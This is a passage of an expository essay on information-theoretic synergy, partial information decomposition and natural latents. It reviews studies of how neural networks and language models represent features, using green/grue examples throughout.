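Synergy can arise without a rule like XOR. Ver Steeg and colleagues illustrate this with a target X and two predictors, Z₁ and Z₂, all Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. X has correlation ρ₁ = 1/2 with Z₁ and ρ₂ = 3/4 with Z₂. These two correlations determine how well each predictor does by itself, but they do not determine the correlation r between the predictors.

Let R² be the proportion of the variance in X that the two predictors explain together (this R has nothing to do with redundancy). Then

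R² = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² − 2ρ₁ρ₂r) / (1 − r²),

I(Z₁, Z₂; X) = −½ log₂(1 − R²).

Ver Steeg and colleagues show that if q also has to be Gaussian, the union information is simply that of the better predictor, so U = −½ log₂(1 − ρ₂²), or about 0.60 bits. (The formulas for U and S in their appendix have the wrong sign, which would make both quantities negative.) The results for four values of r, in bits, are:

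| Correlation r | Joint information | Synergy (joint minus union) | Whole minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| 0 | 1.21 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 0.375 | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 2/3 | 0.60 | 0 | −0.21 |

When r = −0.10, knowing Z₂ alone leaves about 44% of the variance in X unexplained, but knowing both predictors leaves only about 10%. In a three-dimensional plot with X as the height, the points form a thin, tilted plate. Fixing one predictor still allows a wide range of heights, but fixing both allows hardly any. When r = 2/3, knowing both predictors still leaves about 44% unexplained. Z₁ adds nothing to Z₂ in this case because its correlation with X is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, which is what it would be if Z₁ were related to X only through Z₂.

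CI is lowest at a different value, r = 0.375, where the predictors are independent given X and CI is 0. The union-information measure of synergy is still 0.10 bits there. A network trained to minimise CI could therefore learn different features from one trained to minimise the union-information measure.

The example also shows that removing all synergy would be a mistake. The Gaussian model with the least synergy uses only the best predictor of each observed variable. Ver Steeg and colleagues consider this too restrictive and suggest that some synergy may be desirable or even necessary. The brightness of a pixel, for example, may depend on both the lighting and the surface, and neither is a contrived feature. Riedl and Rosas describe a trade-off in which synergy lets a system of a given size encode more information, but the failure of a single part can destroy that information. A high score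 is therefore better evidence against a vocabulary if another predicts the same observations equally well with less synergy, as (c, d) does for colour.

### Independence and low synergy

Researchers who use independence as a proxy for disentangling can measure dependence with the *total correlation*,

TC(Z₁, …, Z_m) = Σ H(Z_j) − H(Z₁, …, Z_m),

which is 0 exactly when the variables are independent. The running example shows why this is a different property from low synergy. Both (c, d) and (g, d) have a total correlation of 0, but their synergies about colour are 0 and 1 bit.

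An identity in Griffith and Koch's paper makes the relationship clearer:

WMS(Z; X) = TC(Z₁, …, Z_m | X) − TC(Z₁, …, Z_m).

The conditional term is the average dependence that remains among the predictors once we know the target. If we know that something is green, it is grue if and only if it is day, so g and d determine each other and the conditional term is 1 bit. But c is fixed once we know the colour, so it can't depend on d. A test for independence uses only the last term of the identity, which is the same for both vocabularies.

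Dependent variables can also have no synergy. Two copies of the colour are completely dependent, and each predicts the colour by itself. In the Gaussian example, the independent predictors have 0.61 bits of synergy, while those with a correlation of 2/3 have none. Natural features are often dependent. For example, an English word that begins with "t" is more likely than other words to have "h" as its second letter. Ver Steeg and colleagues use images of words to test whether minimising synergy separates the letters better than independence does.

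Independent variables can also be redundant. The inputs to AND are independent, but under the union-information measure they share about 0.31 bits of information about the output, because a 0 on either input rules out an output of 1. Griffith and Koch claimed in earlier versions of their paper that independent predictors could not share information about a target, but later corrected this.

### Disputes over PID

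PID becomes much more complicated with more predictors because it has a term for every pattern of access to the information. With three predictors, for example, one term covers information that is available from Z₁ alone and also from Z₂ and Z₃ together. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, note that n predictors give 2ⁿ − 1 equations, while the number of terms is the nth Dedekind number minus two. The Dedekind numbers grow extremely fast.

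| Predictors | Terms | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 |

Riedl and Rosas consider the full decomposition intractable for six or more predictors, and a layer of a neural network can have thousands of neurons. Researchers can instead calculate a few chosen terms, examine all pairs or triplets, or use a single number for the balance between synergy and redundancy. These shortcuts lose information. For example, if a target is 1 when an odd number of three independent fair bits are 1, any two of the bits give no information about the target, so a search of all pairs would find no synergy.

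A deeper problem is that several reasonable requirements contradict one another. Matthias and colleagues prove that no PID can satisfy all three of the following:

- No term is negative.
- Changing the labels of the outcomes does not change any term.
- The redundancy about a pair of targets equals the redundancy about one of them plus the redundancy about the other once we know the first. This is the *target chain rule*.

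The running example shows the conflict. Let the predictors be colour, c, and time, d, and let the target be c and g together. Start with c as the target. Time provides no information about colour, so the predictors share none. Once we know c, the predictor c provides no further information about g, so they again share none and the total is 0 bits. Now start with g. Neither predictor alone provides any information about g, so they share none. But once we know g, c and d each determine c, so they share 1 bit. The total is now 1 bit, although the target is the same pair in a different order.

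A related difficulty arises when c, d and g are the three predictors and the target is all three together. Any two of them determine the third, so the total information is 2 bits. The colour can be obtained from c alone or from d and g together, and the same is true of the other two variables. *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) recalls a proof that, under some common axioms, three of the terms are each 1 bit in this case, so they add up to more than the total. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) recommends relaxing the assumption that the terms add up to the total. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) argues that, under similar axioms, two systems can have the same value for every term but different totals.

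Matthias and colleagues would instead keep the requirement that the terms add up to the total, which they consider part of what a decomposition is, and look for the fault in the other requirements. One could keep the total at 2 bits by letting the remaining terms add up to −1, but it is hard to say what a negative amount of information would mean. Negative terms also appear in simpler cases. If we remove one of the four combinations of colour and time, make the other three equally likely, and use c and d to predict which combination occurred, a redundancy measure that Gomes and Figueiredo examine implies a synergy of −0.251 bits.

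*Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (Gutknecht, 2026) describes another conflict, which arises when one of the predictors is already known. We could discard the terms that this predictor provides from the original decomposition and regroup the rest, or we could calculate a new decomposition for each value of the known predictor and average the results. The two methods agree if and only if redundancy obeys a *source chain rule*, but with three or more predictors, no PID can satisfy this rule and also avoid negative terms. In Gutknecht's counterexample, one predictor provides no information about the target but determines which of the other two is a copy of the target. Established measures differ in which of the two requirements they violate.

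Gottwald and Braun (2024), in *On the Structure of Information*, reject finding synergy by subtraction. They describe each variable by the distinctions it lets us make about the target. In the running example, knowing only g or only d leaves the chance of green at 50%, so neither variable lets us distinguish any cases by colour, and combining their empty sets of distinctions adds nothing. But observing g and d together separates green from blue. They define synergy as the difference between the information the joint observation gives about the target and the information the combined distinctions give, which is again 1 bit here. Synergy defined this way is never negative, but the unique information a variable contributes now depends on whether we observe it before or after the others.

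## Synergy measured in trained networks

Studies of synergy in trained networks seem to conflict. Ver Steeg and colleagues found that discouraging synergy produces features closer to the natural ones, and others have found that information about the correct label becomes less synergistic as a classifier learns. But there is evidence that more synergistic networks generalise better, and that the most synergistic parts of a language model matter most to its performance. Most of the conflict arises because the studies differ in which variables provide the information and what the information is about.

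### An autoencoder that cannot use synergy

Ver Steeg and colleagues built correlational importance (CI), a measure of synergy, into the training of an autoencoder. In an autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an observation, here an image with pixels X_i, into a few latent variables Z_j, and a decoder rebuilds the image by predicting each pixel from the latents. Training normally adjusts both parts, but their method, MinSyn (for "minimum synergy"), trains only the encoder and computes the decoder from a formula.

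In the version for binary variables, the decoder's prediction is

p(X_i = 1 | z) = σ(b_i + Σ_j w_ij z_j), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v)),

and each weight depends on only one latent and one pixel:

w_ij = ln { q₁(1 − q₀) / [q₀(1 − q₁)] },

where q₁ is the probability that the latent is 1 when the pixel is 1, and q₀ is the probability that the latent is 1 when the pixel is 0.

The constant b_i comes from the same statistics. This is the simplified decoder from the definition of CI, so the distribution it uses has a CI of 0. At each training step, the encoder computes the latents for a batch of images, and the formula turns that batch's statistics into decoder weights. The error in the rebuilt images then determines how the encoder changes. For new images, the weights come from a running average of the statistics.

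Suppose a pixel shows the colour c and the latents are g and d. Neither latent alone carries any information about the colour, so both weights are ln 1 = 0 and the decoder can only guess. A latent that matched the colour 90% of the time would have a weight of ln 81, or about 4.4. The decoder would then give the right colour a probability of 90% when the latent matches it and 10% when it doesn't, or 82% on average. The encoder can therefore reduce the error by replacing g with something closer to c. The latents may still contain synergistic information about a pixel, but storing it doesn't reduce the error because this decoder can't use it.

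### The handwritten-word test

To test the method, Ver Steeg and colleagues made images of three-letter words from a public collection of handwritten letters. They took the 300 most common English words and found the eight most frequent letters in each position, which form 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations. The 149 combinations that are English words became the training set, and the other 363 became the test set. Each letter had the same image every time it appeared. Each method had nine latents, enough to encode the eight possible letters in each position with three binary latents (2³ = 8). No method received information about which pixels were adjacent, because that would have made the letters trivial to separate.

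The team then checked whether each latent affected only one letter. They calculated the share of a latent's squared decoder weights that fell on each of the three letters, took the entropy of those shares, and averaged over the nine latents. This average is 0 if every latent affects a single letter. If the logarithms are natural, equal shares give the maximum of ln 3, or about 1.10.

| Method | Character-concentration entropy | Test loss | Training loss |
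|---|---|---|---|
| MinSyn (binary) | 0.558 | 48.12 | 12.94 |
| MinSyn (Gaussian) | 0.670 | 91.26 | 58.68 |
| ICA | 0.824 | 85.23 | 49.83 |
| InfoMax | 0.849 | 85.23 | 49.83 |
| PCA | 0.950 | 85.23 | 49.83 |
| Plain autoencoder | 1.07 | 73.67 | 35.98 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 1.08 | 76.40 | 38.26 |

A latent with 84% of its weight on one letter and 8% on each of the others would score about 0.55, close to binary MinSyn's score. With 70% on one letter and 15% on each of the others, it would score about 0.82, close to ICA's. The plain autoencoder's latents must spread their weight almost evenly over the whole word.

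PCA (principal component analysis) finds the nine-dimensional linear summary with the lowest squared error. ICA (independent component analysis) and InfoMax re-express that summary in latents that are as independent as possible, so all three methods have the same losses. Reconstruction error therefore can't distinguish between the three sets of latents, just as it can't distinguish green from grue. Independence doesn't identify the letters either, because letters in English words depend on one another.

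Ver Steeg and colleagues conclude that the method that best separates the letters also reconstructs the images best. That holds for binary MinSyn, but Gaussian MinSyn has the second-lowest entropy and the highest losses in the table, so separating the letters better did not improve its reconstructions. Its test loss is 91.26, compared with 73.67 for the plain autoencoder. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the Gaussian version has a linear decoder, and no linear decoder with nine latents can beat PCA's squared error on the training images. However, its loss is also higher than PCA's, by about 9 points in training and 6 on the test set.

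Binary MinSyn's advantage over the plain autoencoder is also hard to interpret. It is 25.6 points on the test set and 23.0 on the training set, so most of it reflects a better fit to the training words rather than better transfer to new ones. The plain autoencoder's decoder has the same form and could have learned any weights that the MinSyn formula produces. But binary MinSyn's encoder keeps each latent between 0 and 1, while the plain autoencoder's latents have no upper limit. Nine on-off latents can label exactly 2⁹ = 512 combinations, which suits this dataset unusually well, so the encoder may account for some of the advantage.

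The test also does not include a code as extreme as grue. Both decoders have a single layer, and no single-layer decoder of this kind can compute the XOR of two binary latents. The plain autoencoder must therefore have mixed the letters in a milder way, with many latents contributing to the same pixel. The results come from one small dataset with one image per letter, and the paper gives no figures for variation between runs. Ver Steeg and colleagues call it a proof of concept. It shows that a network trained under a constraint on synergy can learn features that match a reference it never received, in this case the letters.

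### How many neurons a piece of information requires

MinSyn changes how a network learns. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*, wanted to describe what ordinary training does. They treat the neurons in a layer as the predictors and the correct label as the target, and ask how many neurons one has to observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. They use a partial information decomposition (PID), in which each term α contains an amount of information Π_α. Let m_α be the smallest number of neurons that provides this information. If it is available from neuron 3 alone and also from neurons 1 and 2 together, for example, m_α is 1. The *representational complexity* is the weighted average

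C = Σ Π_α m_α / I(S₁, …, S_n; T),

where S₁, …, S_n are the neurons and T is the label. It ranges from 1, when single neurons provide everything, to n, when nothing is available without the whole layer. If 16 neurons each stand for one of 16 equally likely labels, C is 1. If four binary neurons store the same labels as four-digit binary numbers, C is 1.67.

In the running example, any PID without negative terms gives C = 2 when g and d predict colour and C = 1 when c and d do. Ehrlich and colleagues get a different result because their redundancy measure allows negative terms. We can think of their redundancy as what we would learn from being told that at least one of two readings is correct. If something is grue and it is day, the message "grue or day" leaves three cases, only one of which is green. The probability of the true colour falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the redundancy is log₂(2/3)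 = −0.585 bits. In the ordinary vocabulary, "green or day" also leaves three cases, but two of them are green, so the redundancy is log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits.

The information available from single units is the sum of what each provides, minus the redundancy. That is 0 + 0 + 0.585 = 0.585 bits for (g, d) and 1 + 0 − 0.415 = 0.585 bits for (c, d). In both cases the other 0.415 bits require both units, so both vocabularies have

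C = 0.585 × 1 + 0.415 × 2 = 1.415.

With this redundancy measure, representational complexity can't distinguish colour from grue when the units are binary. It does better when the units have more levels. Ehrlich and colleagues report a value of about 1.9 for two eight-level neurons when the target is the XOR of whether each is high or low. The same calculation gives 1.55 when one of the neurons stores the colour by itself and the other is irrelevant.

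### Representational complexity during training

Information inside a trained network is hard to measure because the network is a fixed function, and two different images almost never produce exactly the same unrounded activations. With unlimited precision, someone could work out the image, and so its label, from almost any layer, and the mutual information would hardly change during training. Ehrlich and colleagues avoided this by *quantising* the activations, which means rounding each to one of a few levels. They used four or eight levels and rounded during training as well as analysis, so the network had to compute with the rounded values.

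Their first network classified MNIST handwritten digits. It had three successive layers of only five neurons each, because the full decomposition is not feasible for six or more. Across 20 training runs with eight levels, average accuracy was 99.9% on the training images and 95.1% on the test images. Representational complexity fell during training and was lower in each later layer. In a larger network for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the team analysed two five-neuron layers near the output. Complexity there stayed roughly constant until about the tenth pass through the data, then fell to nearly 1, and was again lower in the later layer.

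The output format doesn't seem to explain this. These networks had one output neuron per class, which is a code with C = 1, but when the team trained an MNIST network to output the digit as a binary number, a code with C = 1.46, complexity in the hidden layers still fell below 1.46. The trend across layers is less certain, because an alternative information measure and an estimate of the number of dimensions the activations occupy also fell during parts of training, but not consistently from layer to layer.

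For a wider layer of ten neurons, the team tried *subsampling*, which means choosing five neurons at random and ignoring the rest. Complexity fell during training in these samples too, but the values varied a great deal, and Ehrlich and colleagues consider the method unsound. It can make complexity look too low, because five neurons can't reveal information that requires six. It can also make complexity look too high, because information that needs two neurons within the sample may be available from a single neuron outside it. They prefer *coarse-graining*, in which they merge the neurons into groups of d and treat each group as one variable. If the merged variables have complexity C̃, the true value satisfies

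C̃ ≤ C ≤ dC̃.

With pairs, the true value is at most twice the measured one. For a layer with thousands of neurons, the groups would have to be so large that the bounds would be very loose.

*Shannon observables* (2025) finds a similar pattern using quantities that scale to larger networks. In a deep classifier, the neurons' redundancy about the label was higher in the deeper layers. Their "vulnerability", roughly how much the information depends on neurons whose loss would destroy it, fell across the layers and over training. In an XOR code, losing either unit destroys the information, so these results fit the idea that ordinary training makes label information easier to reach.

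Ehrlich and colleagues assigned the MNIST labels to images at random and trained a network to memorise them. Each label then covered an arbitrary collection of digits, so the categories were completely gerrymandered. Complexity peaked at around the 200th pass through the data and then fell on the training images, so the network had begun to make even these labels easier to read. It stayed much higher on test images, which also had random labels. With the correct labels, the gap between training and test images was smaller. Low complexity on the training images is therefore poor evidence that a category is natural, though the gap might help to identify memorised categories.

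### Synergy and generalisation

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that networks should combine their inputs synergistically. The original *information bottleneck* theory holds that a good representation keeps information about the label and discards the rest of the information about the input. Their version adds a measure of synergy among the N inputs:

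Syn(X → Y) = I(X; Y) − (1/N) Σ [I(X⁻ⁱ; Y) + I(Xⁱ; Y)],

where Xⁱ is one input and X⁻ⁱ is all the others. For two inputs, this is the whole-minus-sum formula, so a network that receives colour and time scores higher if it reports grue than if it reports colour.

Their theoretical argument concerns random noise ε that is independent of the input. Take two functions whose outputs have the same total information about the input and the noise together. The more synergistic function must have less information about the two taken separately:

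I(s⁺; ε) + I(s⁺; X) < I(s⁻; ε) + I(s⁻; X),

where s⁺ is the output of the more synergistic function and s⁻ that of the other. Westphal and colleagues associate both terms with poor generalisation. Information about the noise suggests that the output is sensitive to small disturbances, and information about the input suggests that the network has memorised irrelevant details.

The inequality follows from the definitions, but the interpretation is doubtful. Suppose the input is the colour, the noise is a fair coin, and the output is their XOR. The output alone provides no information about either, so both terms are 0, the best possible score. But the output changes whenever the coin does, and nobody could recover the colour from it without knowing how the coin landed. Low mutual information with noise therefore does not guarantee that a function ignores noise. Westphal and colleagues accept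 that many synergistic functions are irrelevant to a task, so their full objective also rewards information about the correct label.

They also report an experiment on image classifiers with between 20 and 110 layers, trained on CIFAR10 with randomly cropped and flipped images. A second network learned to predict each classifier's outputs from the original images, without knowing how they had been altered. Its remaining error provided an estimate, meant as an upper bound, of

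I(f; ε | X) / I(f; X, ε),

where f is the classifier's output, X is the original image and ε is the alteration. Classifiers with higher values had a smaller gap between training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.79.

This is evidence of an association, but the ratio does not isolate synergy. In a PID, its numerator is the synergy plus the information that the alteration provides alone, so a network that only output whether an image had been flipped would get the highest possible score. The classifiers also differed in depth, which could affect both the ratio and the gap. In a further experiment, the part of the researchers' objective that penalises information from single inputs, or from all inputs but one, stayed high in networks that learned poorly under strong adversarial attacks. For the larger image classifiers, the researchers had to compress the 3,072 pixel values into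 50 components before measuring synergy, so they chose what counted as an input.

### The synergistic core of a language model

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) studies synergy in large language models. Riedl and Rosas cite it in support of their view that synergy gives claims of emergence a precise meaning. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave models prompts in six categories, from correcting grammar to showing empathy, and had each model generate 100 tokens (words or parts of words). At every token, they recorded the size of each attention head's output as a single number. For one model, they used its experts, subnetworks that the model activates selectively, instead of attention heads.

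For each pair of heads, they then measured how much information the pair's current values give about its next values. Their decomposition has 16 terms because it splits the information at both times. They counted information as synergy only if it was synergistic at both times, and as redundancy only if it was redundant at both times. They ranked each head by how far synergy outweighed redundancy, averaged over all its pairs.

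Synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and the experts of a DeepSeek model showed the same pattern. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call these layers a *synergistic core*, after a similar finding in the human brain. In saved copies of Pythia-1B from different stages of training, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

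They also intervened on the models. Disabling heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' outputs more than disabling them in random order. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered accuracy more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the most redundant heads lowered accuracy least. They then fine-tuned half of the heads in a small mathematics model. With reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, training the more synergistic half gave better results than training a random half or the more redundant half. With supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, it made no significant difference which half they trained.

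The interventions are good evidence that the ranking identifies important heads, but it is less clear that the ranking measures integration between them. Riedl and Rosas describe the redundancy measure as the minimum rule, while the original paper's methods section gives Williams and Beer's older measure. The target here is a pair, and for such targets both measures can mistake different information for shared information, as they do for colour and time. In an ordinary two-predictor PID with either measure, two unrelated heads that each kept repeating one random bit would appear to have 1 bit of synergy. The 16-term version may behave differently, but some of the measured synergy could reflect how well each head predicts itself. Recording only the size of an output also discards its direction, where researchers usually look for features.

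### Different sources and different targets

The studies can now be compared by what provides the information and what it is about.

| Study | Source of the information | Target | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ver Steeg and colleagues | Latents | Each pixel | A decoder that can't use synergy led to latents closer to single letters |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Neurons in one layer | The correct label | Label information needed fewer neurons later in training and in later layers |
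| Westphal and colleagues | Inputs, or an image and its alteration | The output or label | Higher scores accompanied smaller generalisation gaps |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Two attention heads now | The same two heads at the next token | Synergistic heads were in the middle layers and mattered more |

A single network can have high synergy among its inputs and low synergy among its neurons. For example, a network might receive the colour and time of a jellyfish, compute g in one internal unit, and use g to warn swimmers about the poisonous grue species. The inputs have 1 bit of synergy about the warning, because neither input alone gives any information about it. The internal units have none, because g alone determines the warning. Something similar may happen on a larger scale in image classifiers, since a digit's label depends on many pixels together but is easy to read from late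 layers. So the finding that synergy among inputs accompanies good generalisation is compatible with the finding that synergy among neurons falls through the layers.

Synergy among inputs is poor evidence that a feature is gerrymandered. For example, an edge detector for black-and-white images can compute the XOR of two neighbouring pixels, so that it is active when they differ. Neither pixel alone is enough to tell whether there is an edge, yet edges are among the most natural features in an image. A network without such synergy would be limited to features it could read from individual pixels.

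Synergy among attention heads over time does not settle the question either, because the heads' current and future sizes don't identify a concept. A head in the synergistic core could store green, grue or something else. Ver Steeg and colleagues made a similar distinction when comparing their work with integrated information theory, which associates consciousness with high synergy inside a system. They pointed out that such a system could still have low synergy about a particular prediction.

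Representational complexity is more relevant, but it describes a whole layer and uses the label as its reference. It can show that "dog" is hard to read from a layer, but not which neuron stores a contrived category. The MinSyn study measures synergy among latents about separate observations, which bears most directly on gerrymandering. This measure can identify g as a poor feature for predicting appearance if there is an independent reason to choose those observations.

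### When synergy is a defect

Some tasks can't be done without synergy somewhere in the network. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) trained small networks either to copy one of two inputs or to compute their XOR. They measured how neurons in one layer jointly predict the state of the next, then disabled neurons in order of synergy. Disabling the most synergistic neurons hurt performance more than disabling the least synergistic ones, especially in the XOR networks. In other experiments, synergy increased as networks learned several different tasks.

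Ver Steeg and colleagues had speculated that *dropout*, which randomly switches off neurons during training, reduces synergy by making it risky to depend on combinations of neurons. Proca and colleagues found that dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers. Networks trained with dropout to copy an input could lose more than half of their neurons without performing worse. Networks trained on XOR, a task that requires synergy, still failed quickly when they lost synergistic neurons, so dropout had not removed their dependence on synergy.

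Limited space is another reason for a network to use synergy. Sixteen categories require 16 neurons if each has its own, but only four if the network numbers the categories in binary. With an arbitrary numbering, the first digit might be 1 for cats, cars and six other unrelated categories. A researcher who tried to name that neuron would find a gerrymandered feature, but a network with only four binary neurons has too few to give each category its own. Limited space does not justify using the grue vocabulary to predict appearance, because (c, d) needs no more units.

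## Features on which separate observations and separate networks agree

Besides measuring synergy, we can count how many separate observations reveal a feature. Any photograph of a green chair shows that it is green, but to find out whether the chair was grue in the first photograph, we have to know when that photograph was taken. Researchers similarly check whether several networks, or several SAEs trained on one network, learn the same feature. If they do, the feature is less likely to be an accident of one training run.

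### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use agreement between observations to prove a theorem about which concepts one agent can always express in another agent's terms. They start from a problem Quine made famous: two models can make exactly the same predictions and still have completely different internal structures. Yet in practice people understand one another. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have worked out most of the likely meanings before hearing the word.

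Their two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to some observations X₁, …, Xₙ, but each explains the observations with latent variables of their own. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, the observations are independent of one another, so P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = Π P(Xⱼ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: each observation determines Λ by itself, so H(Λ | Xⱼ) = 0 for every j.

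Mediation means Λ accounts for everything the observations have in common. Redundancy is stricter here than in a PID, because every observation must provide all of Λ, not just some shared information about it.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. We can estimate it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the motions of the molecules in one chunk barely helps us predict those in a distant chunk. The colour of a bicycle in a picture meets the redundancy condition if we can determine it from every small patch of the bicycle. It may still fail the mediation condition, because the patches could also share the same lighting.

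Real observations rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also define an error for each. In the notation used for total correlation above, these are

ε_med = TC(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) and ε_red = max H(Λ | Xⱼ).

The mediation error is the dependence that remains among the observations once we know Λ. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains when we know only the least informative observation.

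### Three photographs of one object

Suppose we have three undated photographs of an object that is always green or always blue, with equal probability. The sky in each photograph shows whether it was taken during the day or at night, and the three times of day, d₁, d₂ and d₃, are independent fair bits. Let g₁ be the XOR of the colour c and d₁, so g₁ encodes whether the object was grue or bleen in the first photograph.

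Any one of the photographs shows the colour. The second photograph shows c and d₂, but neither gives any information about d₁, so g₁ is still equally likely to have either value. The same is true of the third photograph, so the second and third each leave 1 bit of uncertainty about g₁. The first photograph reveals g₁, but only because the sky is visible. If someone had taken it against a plain wall, it would also leave 1 bit of uncertainty.

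The table gives these uncertainties in bits for several candidate latents, along with the total correlation that remains among the photographs.

| Candidate | After photograph 1 | After photograph 2 | After photograph 3 | Remaining total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Time d₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The pair (g₁, d₁) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Colour is the only natural latent of the four. The pair (g₁, d₁) meets the mediation condition because it determines the colour, but it also contains a detail of the first photograph that the other photographs don't show.

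*Total correlation explanation* (CorEx), an earlier method by Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan, looks for latents using only the last column. It chooses Λ to maximise TC(X) − TC(X | Λ), the amount of dependence that Λ explains. Each photograph contains 2 bits and the three together contain 4, so their total correlation is 6 − 4 = 2 bits. Colour explains both bits and g₁ explains none. CorEx has no redundancy condition, so a latent that copied all three photographs would also explain 2 bits. To prevent this, CorEx limits how many values a latent can take.

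As with synergy, the test works only if the time of day varies. If we know that the first photograph shows a daytime scene, g₁ and the colour are the same variable, and both are natural latents.

### The theorem about translation

Wentworth and Lorell prove that, for a given set of observations, any latent that meets the mediation condition determines any latent that meets the redundancy condition.

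The proof is short if there are two observations and no errors. Because of redundancy, we can compute Λ′ from either observation, so Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Once we fix the value of Λ, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent. But they are always equal, and independent variables that are always equal must be constant. Each value of Λ therefore determines the value of Λ′.

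If the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty that remains for two observations satisfies

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red is the redundancy error of Λ′.

If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's meets the mediation condition, then Bob's latent must determine Alice's, whatever vocabulary he uses. In the photograph example, Bob could use g₁ and d₁ and compute the colour as their XOR, but Alice can't compute g₁ from the colour. The relabelling argument doesn't rule out this asymmetry, because the conditions involve the photographs as well as the two vocabularies.

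The guarantee holds only for natural latents. Bob could use the first photograph, X₁, as his latent, because X₁ is constant once it is known and therefore independent of X₂. He could use the second photograph for the same reason. For Bob to be able to compute Alice's latent in every case, he must therefore be able to compute it from either photograph alone, which is the redundancy condition. It also follows that if Alice and Bob both have natural latents for the same observations, each latent determines the other.

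Errors weaken the guarantee quickly. If each photograph has a 10% chance of showing the wrong colour, one photograph leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the colour. The theorem then only limits the uncertainty left by Bob's latent to 0.94 bits, barely less than the 1 bit he started with. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations to reduce the error. With six photographs in two batches of three, each batch leaves about 0.14 bits, and the bound falls to about 0.28 bits.

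In a similar example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. An observer who sees the second batch has, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then implies that an observer who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

Some observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if we can work out some shared quantity from each observation alone, and the observations are independent once we know that quantity. A person's height and weight, for example, are correlated, but there is no quantity we can work out from height alone and also from weight alone.

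### Choosing how to divide the data

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the data into observations. Someone who prefers grue could instead rearrange the contents of the photographs into two files. The first file records g₁, d₁ and d₂, and the second records g₁ and d₃. This preserves all the information, because g₁ and d₁ together give the colour. g₁ is the only information the two files share, so it is now a natural latent. Colour is not, because the second file leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about it.

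As with synergy, Goodman's problem returns in the choice of observations, but here there is a reason to prefer the photographs. A photographer can take the third photograph without having seen the first, whereas someone writing the second file has to know what the first photograph shows. Wentworth and Lorell usually think of observations as separate in time or space, although their proof doesn't require it. If we require this separation, the choice of reference depends on how the observations were made and not just on how we describe them. This answers Goodman well for the properties of lasting objects, but it helps less inside a network, where the division into parts is less obvious.

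Even when everyone agrees on the division, a natural latent is unique only up to a change of labels. Suppose all three photographs show the object at the same time of day, d, either day or night. Each photograph now reveals both the colour and the time, so the natural latent is the pair (c, d). But (g, d) carries the same information, and the theorem doesn't favour either pair.

The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the translation can be. Bob can recover colour with a single XOR, but for a network with thousands of units the translation might be too complicated for anyone to find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

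They nevertheless expect many systems to represent natural latents when these exist. A natural latent suits a system with limited capacity because it contains no more than is needed to account for what the observations share. It also contains any information that every observation reveals on its own, which suits a system that can't rely on any particular input. If they are right, separately trained networks should often share features.

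### SAEs trained from different random seeds

Before comparing networks, researchers need to know whether their tools find the same features when run twice on one network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

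The latents of an SAE have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other. It finds the pairing with the highest average *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once for the encoder vectors, which determine when a latent is active, and once for the decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the rebuilt activations. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner and a similarity of at least 0.7 in both pairings.

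Only 42% of latents were shared. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For a larger SAE with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, the shared fraction was 30%. Overlap fell when SAEs had more latents or could have more of them active at once, and rose with longer training.

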